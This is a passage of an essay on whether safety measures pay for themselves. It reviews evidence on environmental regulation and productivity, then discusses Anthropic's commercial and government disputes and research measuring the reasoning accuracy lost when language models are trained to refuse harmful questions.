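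In their review *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, Dechezlepretre and Sato (2017) found that regulation can reduce trade, employment and productivity in the short run, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, though the effects are small compared with general trends. Regulation also led to cleaner technology, but the benefits did not appear large enough to cover the regulated firms' costs. These findings contradict both the strong version and predictions that such rules would ruin whole industries.

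Cohen and Tubb's *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (2018) covers more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The estimates varied widely, and the most likely result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more common for regions and countries than for firms or industries. A country can gain while the regulated firm loses, for instance if another firm sells the new equipment or takes over its customers.

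Average productivity can also rise because some firms close. Lu and Pless (2025), in *Can Environmental Regulation Enhance Productivity?*, studied a regulation that China introduced in the late 1990s. Productivity rose by 5% on average among regulated firms in less polluting industries and did not change in more polluting ones. Part of the gain came from better technology, but part came from firms closing and their business moving to others, which did not benefit the owners of the closed firms.

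The OECD still describes the evidence on the hypothesis as inconclusive. Three decades of research have found many cases in which a rule paid for itself, but little support for promising other firms the same result.

### Does safety cost AI companies anything?

AI companies now make similar claims. The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* reports on a talk Amodei gave in 2026. Asked whether safety and revenue conflict, she answered that most businesses do not want unsafe models and that "it's actually really good for business to be safe". But she acknowledged a newer tension over how quickly to release more capable models.

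In February 2026, her brother Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, described heavy commercial pressure and added that "we make it even harder for ourselves because we have all this safety stuff" (Fortune, 2026). The two statements can both be true, because a reliable product can attract business customers, while testing it for longer or refusing some uses loses sales.

Anthropic's refusal to allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons has already proved expensive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes the company's resulting dispute with the US government. President Trump said in February that he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic is fighting the designation in court and warns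 investors in its prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases.

Researchers also study a more technical drawback, the capability a model loses when developers train it to be safe, which they call the alignment tax or safety tax. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in models that write out their reasoning before answering. They trained such a model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. One set of examples had a short, fixed line of thought before each refusal, and the other had long reasoning. They then tested the model on mathematics and science problems, and on 1,000 new harmful questions.

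| Stage of training | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Share of harmful questions that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After further training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After further training on refusals with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals made the model almost harmless, but worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. Seeing the same brief line of thought a thousand times may teach a model to reason less on every question. Training on long reasoning lowered accuracy by only 7 percentage points, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the harmful questions, about half as many as before.

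The loss of accuracy varied between models. For a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, training with long reasoning lowered accuracy on a graduate-level science test by one point, and harmful answers fell from 51% to 42%. The same training lowered the accuracy of another model, LIMO, by eight points on that test, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Huang and colleagues point out that their results contradict an earlier study by Jiang and colleagues, which found that safety training could even improve reasoning on some tests. Huang's group used open models from early 2025 and a simple training recipe, so we can't infer much from their figures about how much safety training weakens reasoning in current commercial models. But their results do refute the idea that safety training inherently leaves reasoning unharmed.

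Others have since tried to reduce the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several approaches, such as not changing the parts of a model that matter most for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from earlier work that such methods reduce the tax but leave a slight loss.

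A method can also appear to sacrifice no performance because of how its designers measure the tax. *SAVeR²* (2026), which aims to make reasoning models safer without weakening them, defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance compared with the same model before safety training. If performance stays level or rises, the tax is zero. This is a sensible way to test whether users will notice a loss. But suppose a model scores 60 before safety training and 61 after it, and would have scored 64 if its developers had used the same computing time on reasoning. The tax is zero by this definition, although the developers gave up three points.

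The research on the safety tax and Daniela Amodei's remark also concern different returns, accuracy and revenue respectively. Evidence about one can't settle the other, because a model can lose accuracy and still earn more if customers value its refusals, or keep all its accuracy and lose a government contract.

### Whether to use the argument at all

Where safety does pay, saying so is both true and useful. An owner whose trading agent bets four times the Kelly fraction is losing money through overbetting, and will probably accept a cap more readily after learning this than after being told to be prudent. A measure that earns money is also likely to survive a change of management, because even an owner who doesn't care about safety has a reason to keep it. Ambec and colleagues report that the Porter hypothesis was very successful in political debate and that its supporters used it to persuade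 businesses to accept environmental rules.

Safety can also spread through competition. Time's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company* describes Dario Amodei's hope for a "race to the top". Anthropic pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards, partly to push rivals to do the same. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. The timing fits his argument, although the companies may have had other reasons.

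The main objection is that a company persuaded by profit to adopt safety measures has no reason to keep them when the profit disappears. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic removed from its policy the commitment that could have held back a release, and replaced it with goals on which it publishes its own assessment. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that one-sided commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and argued that the world is no safer if one company pauses while the others race on. That may be right, but it means competition can weaken a voluntary limit as well as spread it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and notes that the company will not slow development unilaterally.

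Overselling a trading limiter can also make buyers distrust the next one. A buyer who installs it to raise returns may remove it after finding that smaller stakes would have worked better. If the seller had promised only smaller drawdowns, the buyer would have no reason to feel misled.

The argument is weakest where other people bear the harm. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, observes that the prospectus treats dangers such as job losses and rogue agents as possible costs to the company, and leaves out the harm the company's products might do to everyone else. Chakravorti and Oxfam keep a 103-entry register of such harms, and he proposes that Anthropic publish a second document on risks to the public. The omission is not surprising, since a prospectus is written for investors, but it shows how little of the harm a profit calculation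 may include.

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and prevents a 1% chance of an accident that would do $5 billion of damage to outsiders. The safeguard prevents $50 million of expected damage, so it is well worth its price to society. But if the company has limited liability and only $500 million to lose, the safeguard saves it at most $5 million on average, so buying it leaves the company at least $5 million poorer on average.

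Compulsory insurance could in principle make the company pay for the whole risk, but it may not be available for the largest accidents. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. A seller who told the company in this example that the safeguard pays for itself would be wrong, and the company's accountants would discover the error. Palmer and colleagues held that environmental programmes must justify their costs by their benefits to society. By that standard the case for the safeguard is strong, because it is worth $40 million to society after its cost, but the seller needs to make that case to legislators and regulators, who can require the company to buy it.
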